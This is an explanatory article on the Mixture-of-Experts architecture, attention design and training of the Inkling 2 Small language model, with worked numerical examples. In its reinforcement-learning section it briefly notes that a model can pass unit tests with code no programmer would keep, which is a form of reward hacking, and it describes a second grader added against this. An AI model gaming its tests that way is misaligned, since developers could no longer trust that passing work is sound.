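# The architecture and reasoning-effort control of Inkling 2 Small

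## What Inkling 2 Small is and the background needed to understand it

Inkling 2 Small is a large language model from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which announced it on 5 November 2026 as the start of its second generation of models. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes it as a Mixture-of-Experts model, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. It has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. The model takes text and images as input and outputs text. It also has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers, which the lab calls variable effort.

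Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model. The total count includes every parameter the model stores, while the active count includes only those used to compute one token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Inkling 2 Small leaves about 97% of its parameters unused for any given token. From here on, B stands for billion.

Program code counts as text, and much of what the lab showed at launch was code. The model wrote a city-building game that generates every building, texture and car without ready-made artwork, and a PC emulator in Python that boots a real Linux kernel. Image input helps with this work because the model can look at an image of its own half-finished web page or 3D scene and then revise the code.

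Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab. IBM's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* recounts that the company pitched its first model as something developers could shape for their own needs. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) likewise reported that the company focused more on customization than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Customers can customize models through the lab's Tinker platform by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on their own data.

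### The Inkling family

The lab brought out four Inkling models in a little over four months.

| Model | Date (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975B | 41B | Text, images, audio |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276B | 12B | Text, images, audio |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594B | 17B | Text, images |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4B | 3.4B | Text, images |

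The parameter counts are Thinking Machines Lab's own. Those for the other three models come from its *Inkling*, *Introducing Inkling-Small* and *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (all 2026).

The "Small" in Inkling 2 Small refers to its place in the model family rather than its absolute size. It has more than twice the total parameters of Inkling-Small and about 60% of those of the original Inkling. The two Small models are closer in active parameters, with 17B per token for Inkling 2 Small and 12B for Inkling-Small, while the original Inkling uses 41B. The lab describes its models as a ladder of different sizes, according to Park Jeong-hwan's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. At the November launch, the lab promised that other sizes would follow soon, and Inkling 2 Mini arrived fifteen days later.

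The accepted inputs also differ between generations. Both first-generation models accept text, images and audio and produce text, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Inkling 2 Small dropped audio, and Park notes that the lab gave no reason for the change. Inkling 2 Mini also takes only images and text, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

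Mini activates 3.4B distinct parameters per token, but it runs its middle layers three times for each token, so the lab counts 5.4B parameter uses. It needs about 20 GB of memory and fits on a laptop, while the other three models are far too large to do so.

On launch day, the lab offered Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker. It scheduled the release of the weights (the model's parameters, as files anyone could download and run) for the following week under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, after external safety testing and red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to draw harmful behavior out of a model. The lab had released the weights of both first-generation models on launch day. The change follows a policy set out on 31 July in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Because nobody can recall weights once they are public, the policy is that each stage should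 widen access only when the evidence supports it. Tinker serves as a middle stage, since customers can train the model on their own data while the lab can still monitor what they do and withdraw access.

### Tokens, parameters and layers

One small problem is enough to show how a model of this kind works:

*A tray holds 12 eggs. Three trays arrive and 5 eggs break. How many are whole?*

Before the model can process this, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, a rare word may take several, and punctuation marks get their own. The egg problem is roughly twenty tokens long. An image enters the same sequence after a separate part of the model converts it into a form the rest of the model can process alongside text.

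How finely a tokenizer splits text matters because providers charge by the token and a model's context, the amount of material it can handle at once, is limited in tokens (one million for Inkling 2 Small). The second generation came with a new tokenizer. Park compared the two tokenizers on Korean text and found that Inkling 2 Small needs about 31% more tokens than Inkling-Small for the same passage. This is one person's count in one language and may not carry over to English, but for Korean users the extra tokens offset part of any saving in the price per token.

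The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and everything it does after that is arithmetic on these vectors. Inkling's vectors are 6,144 numbers long, according to architecture notes by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. The parameters are the numbers by which the model multiplies the vectors. A matrix that turns one vector of that length into another has 6,144 × 6,144 entries, or about 38 million parameters, and a large model has many matrices, which is how the count reaches the hundreds of billions. Training sets the parameters. They stay fixed when someone uses the model, and only the vectors change from one prompt to the next.

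The matrices are arranged in layers, and the vectors pass through the layers in order. Inkling has 66 layers, Inkling-Small has 42, and Inkling 2 Small has 48. These models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Each transformer layer has two parts, attention followed by a feed-forward block.

Attention moves information between tokens. On its own, the vector for "break" holds nothing about what breaks or how many. In the standard form of attention, the layer computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. For token *i*, with keys of length *d*, the weight on an earlier token *j* is

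weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

where the sum runs over every token *m* up to and including *i*. Suppose there were only three tokens to compare, and the term in the exponent came to 2, 1 and 0. The weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of the information would come from the first token and a little from the others. At "break", a trained model might put most of the weight on "eggs" and "5". The layer adds the result to the token's vector, which now carries something closer to "five eggs break".

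The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the original vector. In Inkling 2 Small, the designers split this block into small sub-networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token on the tokenizer's list, and the software running the model picks one as the next piece of the answer.

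### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Running a model on a prompt has two phases with very different demands on the hardware. In prefill, the model processes the input. All twenty or so tokens of the egg problem are available from the start, so the hardware can push them through each layer together. In decoding, the model produces the output one token at a time, because every new token depends on the one before. If the answer begins "31 eggs", the model cannot start on "eggs" until "31" has been through all 48 layers. Generating a long answer is therefore slower than processing a long prompt.

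The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a later token arrives, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. To write the next token, the model computes a query, key and value for the newest token only, and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache. Decoding would be much slower still without the cache, because the model would have to reprocess all the earlier tokens each time it wrote a new one.

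This shortcut uses extra memory. After prefill on the egg problem, the cache holds about twenty keys and twenty values for each layer, and it gains one more of each with every token the model writes. That takes little memory, but with a context of a million tokens, a layer whose attention covers the whole context needs a million of each, and the machine needs a separate cache for every user it is serving. Unlike the parameters, which take up the same amount of memory whatever the prompt, the cache grows with the conversation. This is a large part of why designers limit how far back some layers can reach.

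### Chain of thought and reinforcement learning

A model can answer the egg problem immediately with "31", or it can first write out that three trays hold 3 × 12 = 36 eggs and that 36 − 5 = 31. This written reasoning is called the chain of thought. It helps because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a hard problem may need more steps than fit into one pass. Once the model has written "36", the number is part of the text, and the model can attend to it when doing the subtraction.

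The model generates reasoning tokens one at a time, just as it does answer tokens, and each one adds to the KV cache. With ten times as much reasoning, users pay for and wait for roughly ten times as many tokens, most of which are wasted on an easy question. Inkling 2 Small's effort setting is meant to balance the benefit of more reasoning against the added expense and delay.

People can also read the chain of thought to check what a model is doing. Inkling 2 Mini, a related model, runs its middle layers repeatedly, which lets it do more work on each token without writing that work down for people to read. Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on a research model with an adjustable number of loops. When the model wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning, its time horizon, a measure of how long a task it can manage, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. When it was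 allowed to, its chain of thought got shorter as the number of loops increased but stayed legible.

Models learn to reason usefully during training, which has several stages. The first and by far the broadest is pretraining, which adjusts a model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of material. The original Inkling was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Later stages can use more selective material, including the output of other models. Axios reported that in the final phase of Inkling's training, the lab used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

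In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task instead of being shown a text to copy. A grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Suppose the model attempts the egg problem eight times. Five attempts end in 31 and get a reward of 1. Three don't subtract the broken eggs, end in 36 and get 0. The update makes the token choices in the five correct attempts more likely and those in the other three less likely. If attempts that write out 3 × 12 before subtracting succeed more often, the model learns to do this more often, even though no one told it to.

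What the model learns then depends on the grader. For code, the obvious grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right results, but a model can pass them with code that no programmer would want to keep. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and for many of them it added a second grader, an AI agent that judged both the model's approach and whether the code passed. The lab credits the new model's gains to improvements at every step of training, particularly more efficient pretraining and a single large run of reinforcement learning.

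## How a sparse Mixture-of-Experts layer works

A Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward block that a dense model runs for every token with a set of experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so designers can increase the number of parameters by adding experts without adding much computation per token.

Most experts are routed experts, which process only the tokens the router sends them. Some designs, including the first generation of Inkling, also have shared experts, which process every token.

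### The path of one token

The steps below follow Thinking Machines Lab's description of the original Inkling. In the egg problem, the vector *x* for the token "break" carries something like "five eggs break" after attention. Because *x* includes this context, the same word can go to different experts in different sentences.

The router first gives each expert a score. In the standard form, it holds one learned vector *r*ᵢ for each expert *i*, as long as *x* itself. It takes the dot product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) and squeezes the answer into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

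*s*ᵢ = σ(*r*ᵢ · *x*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

Here, many earlier MoE models used a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Softmax scores add up to 1, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall. With a sigmoid, each expert's score depends on that expert's vector alone.

The router then keeps the *k* routed experts with the highest scores. The layer saves computation by not running the others for this token. Shared experts always run, so the router doesn't select among them.

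Each expert that runs computes an output from the same input *x*. In its simplest form, an expert is a small feed-forward block with its own matrices, *U*ᵢ and *V*ᵢ, and a non-linear function φ:

*E*ᵢ(*x*) = *V*ᵢ φ(*U*ᵢ *x*).

The last step combines the outputs. Inkling normalizes the scores of the chosen routed experts and the shared experts jointly, which means it scales them together so that they add up to 1. The simplest way to do this is to divide each score by the total:

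*g*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of *s*ⱼ over the chosen and shared experts,

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), over the same experts,

*x*′ = *x* + *y*.

The new vector *x*′ goes to the next layer, where a separate router selects from a separate set of experts.

The router is much smaller than the experts it scores. Inkling's router scores both the shared and the routed experts, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). It has a vector of 6,144 numbers for each of the 258 experts, or about 1.6 million parameters per layer, compared with about 38 million in a single 6,144-by-6,144 matrix.

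### A toy layer with four routed experts

Suppose the vector for "break" has only two entries, *x* = (2, 1). The layer has four routed experts, A to D, and one shared expert, with *k* = 2. The router vectors below are made up.

| Expert | Router vector | Dot product with *x* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| B | (−1.0, 0.6) | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| C | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
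| D | (0.3, −0.6) | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Shared | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.4 | 0.60 |

A and C have the two highest scores among the routed experts, so the layer runs A, C and the shared expert, and skips B and D. The three scores add up to 2.0. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.4 for A, 0.3 for C and 0.3 for the shared expert.

Now suppose A outputs (1, 3), C outputs (2, −1) and the shared expert outputs (0, 2). The weighted sum is

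*y* = 0.4 × (1, 3) + 0.3 × (2, −1) + 0.3 × (0, 2) = (1.0, 1.5),

and the vector that leaves the layer is (2, 1) + (1.0, 1.5) = (3.0, 2.5).

The shared expert is meant to handle processing that nearly every token needs, such as basic grammar. Without it, many routed experts would each have to learn and store the same things.

Joint normalization also lets the balance between general and specialized processing vary from token to token. The shared expert's weight would have fallen to 25% if A and C had both scored 0.9, and risen to 67% if the best two routed experts had scored only 0.2 and 0.1. Hugging Face calls this arrangement a "shared experts sink", an apt name because the shared experts take more of the weight when no routed expert matches the token well.

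DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the lab largely based its MoE design, instead normalizes only the scores of the chosen routed experts and adds the shared expert's output at full strength, however well the routed experts match the token. In the toy layer, the basic version of that formula gives A a weight of 0.57 and C a weight of 0.43, and *y* becomes about (1.43, 3.29).

### Why routers collapse and how a bias prevents it

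Training has to teach the router and the experts at the same time, and left alone, this tends to go wrong. The reason is visible in how the output changes when one score changes. For an expert *j* that runs,

∂*y* / ∂*s*ⱼ = (*E*ⱼ(*x*) − *y*) / *Z*.

Raising an expert's score moves the combined output towards that expert's output. Training raises the score if doing so would reduce the model's error, and lowers it if raising it would increase the error. For a routed expert outside the top *k*, the derivative is zero, so the token changes neither the expert's matrices nor its router vector, and provides no evidence about whether that expert would have done better.

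At the start of training all the experts are random, but a few happen to get slightly higher scores. They process more tokens, so they improve faster, and training then raises their scores further, which sends them still more tokens. The other experts stay close to their random starting point. When the router occasionally picks one, its output is poor and training lowers its score. In the extreme case, the toy layer sends every token to A and C, and half of its routed experts go unused. A layer that chooses 6 of 256 experts could end up with 250 unused.

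Even a much milder imbalance slows the hardware down, because large models spread their experts over many chips and the layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. Suppose 1,000 tokens arrive at the toy layer. Each needs two routed experts, so there are 2,000 assignments, or 500 per expert if the load is even. If A gets 900, C gets 700, D gets 300 and B gets 100, and each expert has its own chip, the layer takes about 1.8 times as long as it would with an even load. To prevent such delays, some early systems set a maximum number of tokens per expert and let any overflow skip the experts in that layer, which left some tokens unprocessed.

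The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty that training minimizes along with the prediction error. A common version for *N* experts is

*L* = α *N* Σ *f*ᵢ *P*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is the fraction of assignments that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is that expert's average share of the router's scores, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When the load is even, the sum times *N* is 1. With the loads above, and score shares that match them, it is 4 × (0.45² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.05²) = 1.4, so training has a reason to even things out.

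However, this penalty changes the router for reasons unrelated to predicting the next token correctly. If A is the best expert for a token, reducing the prediction error pushes A's score up while the penalty pushes it down. A large α can therefore make the model worse, but a small one may not stop the imbalance.

DeepSeek-V3 and Inkling use a load-balancing bias instead. Each routed expert gets one extra number, *b*ᵢ, which the router adds to the score when it selects experts. It leaves the bias out when it computes the weights:

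select the *k* experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, then compute *g*ᵢ from *s*ᵢ alone.

The biases are adjusted according to each expert's load, not the prediction error. After each training step, the program counts how many tokens each expert received. It lowers the bias of every expert with an above-average load by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of every expert with a below-average load by the same amount. In DeepSeek-V3, this amount was 0.001 for most of training.

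In the toy layer, A and C are overloaded and B and D are underused. Suppose this lasts for 60 training steps and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the scores for "break" don't change. A and C then have biases of −0.06, and B and D have biases of +0.06.

| Routed expert | Score | Bias | Score used for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.06 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
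| D | 0.50 | +0.06 | 0.56 |

The router now picks A and D. A is still selected because its original score was far higher than the others, while D now ranks slightly above C. The bias affects only which experts run, and the weights of their outputs still come from the original scores. Dividing 0.80 for A, 0.50 for D and 0.60 for the shared expert by their sum, 1.9, gives weights of 0.42, 0.26 and 0.32. This method also needs no extra loss term that would compete with the prediction error.

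The method sends some tokens to an expert that wasn't their best match, but it also gives D training examples it would otherwise have missed, and D may become the better choice for some of them. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang et al., DeepSeek, 2024) compared the two remedies on models of about 1B and 3B parameters. The bias gave a more even load and slightly better predictions.

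Auxiliary-loss-free balancing also evens out the load only on average over all the text in a training step, so most tokens in a single long document can still go to a few experts. DeepSeek-V3 therefore kept a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within one text.

Training determines what each expert does, and nobody assigns experts to subjects such as law or chemistry. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang and colleagues looked for specialization by topic in a model with eight experts per layer and found no obvious pattern. The router's choices tracked features of the text such as code indentation more closely than topic. DeepSeek's researchers did find some specialization by type of text, and more of it in a model balanced with a bias than in one balanced with an auxiliary loss.

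### Where the design came from

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed training several networks together with a gating network that weights their outputs. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer and colleagues made the layer sparse at large scale by running only the top few of up to thousands of experts. Google researchers later brought the technique to transformers. In 2024, DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMoE* split the experts into smaller ones, so that the router could combine more of them for the same computation, and set some aside as shared experts. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671B parameters, 37B of them active. Each of its MoE layers has 1 shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which a token uses 8.

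### Expert counts in the Inkling models

All four Inkling models use MoE layers.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per MoE layer | Chosen per token | Fraction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 66 | 256 | 6 | 2.3% |
| Inkling-Small | 42 | 256 | 6 | 2.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 48 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |

Both first-generation models also have 2 shared experts in each MoE layer, according to Thinking Machines Lab's launch post for Inkling and its model card for Inkling-Small. So each token uses 8 experts per layer in total. Like DeepSeek-V3, the models have 256 routed experts per layer, but they use two fewer of them per token and have two shared experts instead of one.

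Raschka points out that the first two layers of Inkling have ordinary dense feed-forward blocks, which leaves 64 sparse MoE layers. Together, those layers contain 64 × 256 = 16,384 routed experts. Each token uses 384 of them, along with all 128 shared experts.

Inkling 2 Small has 48 layers and uses 8 of 384 experts per token, according to both Park and *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, a RigBase page that collects speed measurements from home hardware. Both draw on the lab's model card. The router has 50% more experts to choose from than in the first generation and picks two more per token, so the fraction it picks hardly changes.

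The number of possible combinations changes much more. There are about 370 billion ways to choose 6 experts from 256, and about 11 quadrillion ways to choose 8 from 384. A larger pool of experts lets the model match its processing more closely to each token, which was DeepSeek's argument for using many small experts. The count is only an upper limit on variety, though, because a trained router uses some combinations far more often than others.

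Inkling 2 Mini picks the same number of experts as Inkling 2 Small, but from a pool one third the size, with 128 routed experts per layer. These figures come from TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a software directory's summary of the model card, and Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* also gives the 128 figure. Mini runs the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times, so each token goes through 48 layer passes, as many as in Inkling 2 Small.

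A model's size depends on its number of layers and the size of the matrices in them, as well as on its expert count. Inkling and Inkling-Small have the same number of experts per layer, but Inkling has about 3.5 times as many parameters. Inkling has 66 layers and Inkling-Small has 42, which accounts for a factor of about 1.6. Most of the remaining difference must come from larger matrices within each layer.

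### How sparse routing differs from similar ideas

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In the lab's comparison table for Inkling 2 Mini, Google's Gemma 4 31B has 30.7B parameters, all of them active. Mini stores nearly as many but uses only about an eighth of them for each token. An MoE model differs from a dense one in its feed-forward blocks. In both, every token goes through the attention part of every layer.

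Pruning also reduces computation, but it does so by permanently deleting parameters. An engineer removes weights that contribute little, then usually trains the smaller model a bit more to recover lost performance. An MoE model keeps all its experts, and an expert that isn't used for one token may be used for the next.

Even a short prompt uses many more experts than a single token does, so the machine has to keep all of them available. Suppose the router selects 8 of Inkling 2 Small's 384 experts for each token, evenly and independently of the other tokens. The chance that a given expert in a layer has not run after *n* tokens is then (1 − 8/384)ⁿ. After the twenty or so tokens of the egg problem, about a third of the experts in each layer will have run at least once. After 200 tokens, more than 98% will have. The true numbers will be lower because tokens in text on one subject tend to use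 the same experts.

Engineers can combine the two methods by pruning whole experts that the router rarely picks. But an expert that it rarely picks on the test prompts may matter for a language or task that those prompts left out.

An MoE router chooses experts for each token in every MoE layer, whereas the routers in some AI products choose between whole models. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent easy requests to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Such a router typically chooses once per request, and the chosen model writes the whole answer. A single MoE expert can't answer a request because it only turns one vector into another.

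Among companies that host models, "routing" can also mean choosing which company handles a request. Hugging Face can automatically route developers' Inkling requests to their preferred hosting company, or to the cheapest or fastest one. This determines whose computers run the model but doesn't affect which experts a token uses.

The number of experts per token is fixed in each model's design, so Inkling's effort setting does not change it. Any extra reasoning tokens go through the same routing steps as the rest.

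## The rest of the architecture: attention, short convolutions and image input

Apart from its experts, each layer of a first-generation Inkling model has attention and small operations called short convolutions, which help attention move information between tokens. Both differ from common practice, as does the way images and sound enter the model. Inkling 2 Small changes several of these parts.

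### Local and global attention layers

Of Inkling's 66 layers, 11 use global attention, which covers the whole context, as every attention layer does in a standard transformer. The other 55 are local layers that use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the latest 512 tokens. The layers repeat in a pattern of five local layers followed by one global layer, ending with a global layer.

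For the egg problem this makes no difference, because all twenty or so tokens fit inside the window. But if a user puts the egg problem at the top of a 300-page document and asks the question again at the end, only a global layer can reach back to "12 eggs". The local layers after it can then use the information it retrieved. Local layers can also pass information along in stages, since a token 500 places back already carries information from tokens before it. Five local layers in a row can carry information across roughly 2,500 tokens.

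Each attention layer runs the query, key and value computation in many parallel copies, called heads, with different matrices each time. Inkling has 64 query heads per layer. Storing 64 sets of keys and values for every token would take a lot of memory, so several query heads share one key-value head. This is called grouped-query attention.

Thinking Machines Lab's launch post and Raschka's notes differ on how many key-value heads the local layers have. Raschka gives 16 for local layers and 8 for global ones. These numbers match the released model's values, which FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, lists on its page for a miniature test version of Inkling. The model's default settings in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, also contain the same two numbers, although they list 24 layers in the image network where the released model has 4.

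### What the pattern saves at 256K tokens

Each key or value in Inkling is 128 numbers long, and each number takes 2 bytes in the 16-bit format that the lab released. The cache for one token in one layer therefore takes

2 (a key and a value) × key-value heads × 128 × 2 bytes.

That comes to 4,096 bytes per token in a global layer and 8,192 in a local one. With a 256K context, one global layer has to store all 262,144 tokens, which takes 1.07 GB, while one local layer stores only 512 and needs about 4 MB.

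| Context | 11 global layers | 55 local layers | Total | If all 66 layers were global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 0.4 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 2.2 GB |
| 64K | 3.0 GB | 0.2 GB | 3.2 GB | 17.7 GB |
| 256K | 11.8 GB | 0.2 GB | 12.0 GB | 70.9 GB |
| 1M | 47.2 GB | 0.2 GB | 47.5 GB | 283.5 GB |

At 256K tokens, the pattern makes the cache almost six times smaller. A machine serving ten such conversations at once would need about 120 GB for their caches instead of 709 GB. Grouped-query attention saves even more memory. With a separate key-value head for each of the 64 query heads, a model with 66 global layers would need 567 GB for a single conversation instead of about 71 GB.

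The table also suggests why the designers could give the local layers twice as many key-value heads as the global layers. The extra heads add only about 0.1 GB in total, however long the conversation gets. Doubling the heads in the global layers would add 11.8 GB at 256K tokens.

Past about 5,000 tokens, the global layers account for most of the cache, so any further saving has to come from them. *TML Inkling on vLLM* (2026), a post by the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that these layers can become a bottleneck. The team planned to try 8-bit numbers there, which would roughly halve the memory at some risk to accuracy.

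### A learned bias for position

The attention formula scores a pair of tokens, such as "break" and "5", using only the contents of their two vectors, so the score would be the same whether the tokens were side by side or a page apart. Most current models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Inkling instead adds to each score a learned number that depends on the distance between the two tokens.

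LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) sets out the computation. Besides a query, a key and a value, each head computes a fourth, shorter vector *r* for each token. The layer also holds a learned vector *p* for every distance. The score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* is then

score(*i*, *j*) = α *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ + *r*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ₋ⱼ,

where α is a scaling factor like the 1/√*d* in the standard formula.

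In the earlier example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third token is the nearest and has a bias of 3, while the other two have a bias of 0, the scores become 2, 1 and 3, and the weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The nearest token now supplies most of the information, even though its content was the worst match.

Because *r* comes from the current token, the same distance can produce different biases for different tokens. In code, for instance, a head might put most of its weight on the immediately preceding tokens when the current token is a dot, but spread its weight more widely when the current token is a closing bracket.

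The bias covers all 512 tokens that a local layer can attend to, but only the nearest 1,024 in a global layer. A global layer can still attend to tokens farther back, but the bias is zero for all of them, so it doesn't distinguish a token 2,000 places back from one 200,000 places back. Information about their order has to come from the content, such as page numbers or headings, or from what other layers have added to the vectors.

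Long contexts create another difficulty for global layers, because a softmax spreads its weight over every token. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and all the others score 0. The relevant token gets about 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only about 1% among 262,144. LMSYS describes a scaling factor in the global layers that can grow with the logarithm of the context length, which makes high scores stand out more. Local layers don't need this scaling because their window has a fixed size.

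According to vLLM, the position bias complicates memory access and significantly slows the standard attention code. Thinking Machines Lab and Colfax Research wrote a new version for Nvidia chips that arranges the biases in memory beforehand, so that the chip can load them in order. The bias needed specially written code on AMD chips too, so vLLM could not run Inkling on them at launch, although SGLang, which LMSYS develops, could.

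### Four short convolutions per layer

A short convolution adds to each token's vector a little of the vectors just before it. It works on each entry of the vector separately. For entry *c* of the vector at position *t*, the new value is

*y*(*t*, *c*) = *x*(*t*, *c*) + Σ *w*(*c*, *d*) *x*(*t* − *d*, *c*), for *d* = 0, 1, 2, 3.

The weights *w* are learned and stay the same for every token and prompt, whereas attention weights depend on what the tokens contain.

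For example, one entry of the vectors for "and 5 eggs break" might have the values 0, 4, 1 and 2. Training might have set the weights to 0 for the current token, 0.5 for the token before it, 0.25 for the one before that and 0 for the earliest. The new value at "break" is then 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.5, which includes something from both "eggs" and "5".

Every Inkling layer applies short convolutions in four places: to the keys, the values, the attention output and the feed-forward output. Hugging Face's intuition is that using convolutions to combine neighboring tokens leaves attention and the experts more capacity for other work.

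The convolution on the keys, for example, can let one attention layer do what takes two in a plain transformer. Suppose a text mentions "Mira Murati" once and later contains "Mira" again. To predict "Murati", the model has to find the token that followed the first "Mira", which it can only do if that token's key contains some information about the token before it. In a plain transformer, an earlier attention layer has to add this information, but the convolution can add it in the same layer that does the search.

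Each convolution has four weights per vector entry, so the convolutions in all 66 layers account for about 4 million of the model's 975 billion parameters. They also use a small, constant amount of memory because the software keeps only the last few vectors rather than the whole context, as Raschka explains in an account of the technique in other models. For Inkling, this is roughly 6 MB per conversation.

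The short convolutions take more time than their size suggests, because each token passes through 264 of them and starting each operation on a chip adds time. LMSYS merged the convolutions on the attention and feed-forward outputs with the neighboring steps. The merged operation ran two to almost four times as fast as the separate ones and raised overall throughput by 5 to 8%.

### What changed in Inkling 2 Small

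On the day the lab released the weights, the researcher Songlin Yang wrote that Inkling 2 Small combines attention residuals with "canon" layers, which sit after the attention and feed-forward outputs. The two ideas come from separate papers.

Canon layers perform the same operation as the short convolutions in the first generation of Inkling, with the same width of four. Each layer takes a weighted sum of the current vector and the three before it, then adds the result to the current vector. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu introduced canon layers in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) and named them after the musical canon, in which one voice repeats another after a delay. Allen-Zhu mostly placed them before or inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, but Yang describes them after each block. The first generation has two of its four convolutions there. If Yang's description is complete,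 Inkling 2 Small has dropped the other two, which were on the keys and values.

Allen-Zhu tested canon layers by training small models on artificial tasks, each designed to isolate one skill. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of links through a shuffled list, and canon layers roughly doubled the length of chain it could follow. Canon layers also made transformers with no position information perform as well as transformers with RoPE. This is relevant to Inkling because it suggests that convolutions can supply some of the order information a model would otherwise get from its position method.

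Attention residuals are the bigger change. In an ordinary transformer, each block adds its output to the token's vector, so after *n* blocks the vector is a plain sum,

*x* = *v*₀ + *v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ,

where *v*₀ is the token's initial vector and the other terms are the outputs of the blocks. Every term has a weight of 1. The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026), from Moonshot AI, argues that this makes the vector grow without control and dilutes what each layer contributes.

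In a model as deep as Inkling 2 Small, with 48 layers and two blocks in each, the final sum has 97 terms. If these were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the sum would be about √97, or almost 10, times as long as any one of them. Transformers usually rescale the vector before each block, which would reduce every contribution to about a tenth of its original length. A late layer could have more influence only by producing a larger output, which would make the sum grow further.

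With attention residuals, each layer computes its own weights for the earlier outputs. A simple version has three steps:

1. The layer holds a learned query vector and takes its dot product with each earlier output, after rescaling the outputs to a common size.
2. A softmax turns these scores into weights.
3. The layer uses the weighted sum of the earlier outputs as its input, in place of the plain sum.

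Suppose the earlier outputs are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 2). An ordinary transformer passes on their sum, (3, 6). With attention residuals, scores of 2, 1 and 0 again give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the next layer receives about (1.6, 1.6). The weights depend on the outputs, so they differ from token to token. Attention residuals combine information from different depths for the same token, while ordinary attention combines information from different tokens.

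The drawback is that the hardware has to keep all the earlier outputs available and, in a large model, send them between chips. The Kimi Team therefore proposed a block version, which adds up the outputs within each group of layers as usual and applies the learned weights only to the group totals. With 48 layers in eight groups of six, for example, a layer would combine at most nine or so vectors instead of up to 97.

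Raschka's *Attention Residuals* describes the reported gains as consistent but modest, for about 4% more training cost and 2% more inference cost. Before Inkling 2 Small, the technique had already been used in Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model that Moonshot released in July (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

### Image and audio input

The first generation has no separate vision encoder. The software cuts an image into patches of 40 × 40 pixels, and a small four-layer network merges the pixels of each patch step by step into one vector. An image of 1,000 × 800 pixels becomes 25 × 20 = 500 vectors, which enter the same layers as the text. The small network processes each patch separately, so only the main model combines information from different patches.

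Images therefore use context in proportion to their area. The lab recommends that each side be between 40 and 4,096 pixels, and a square image at the upper limit would take more than 10,000 patches.

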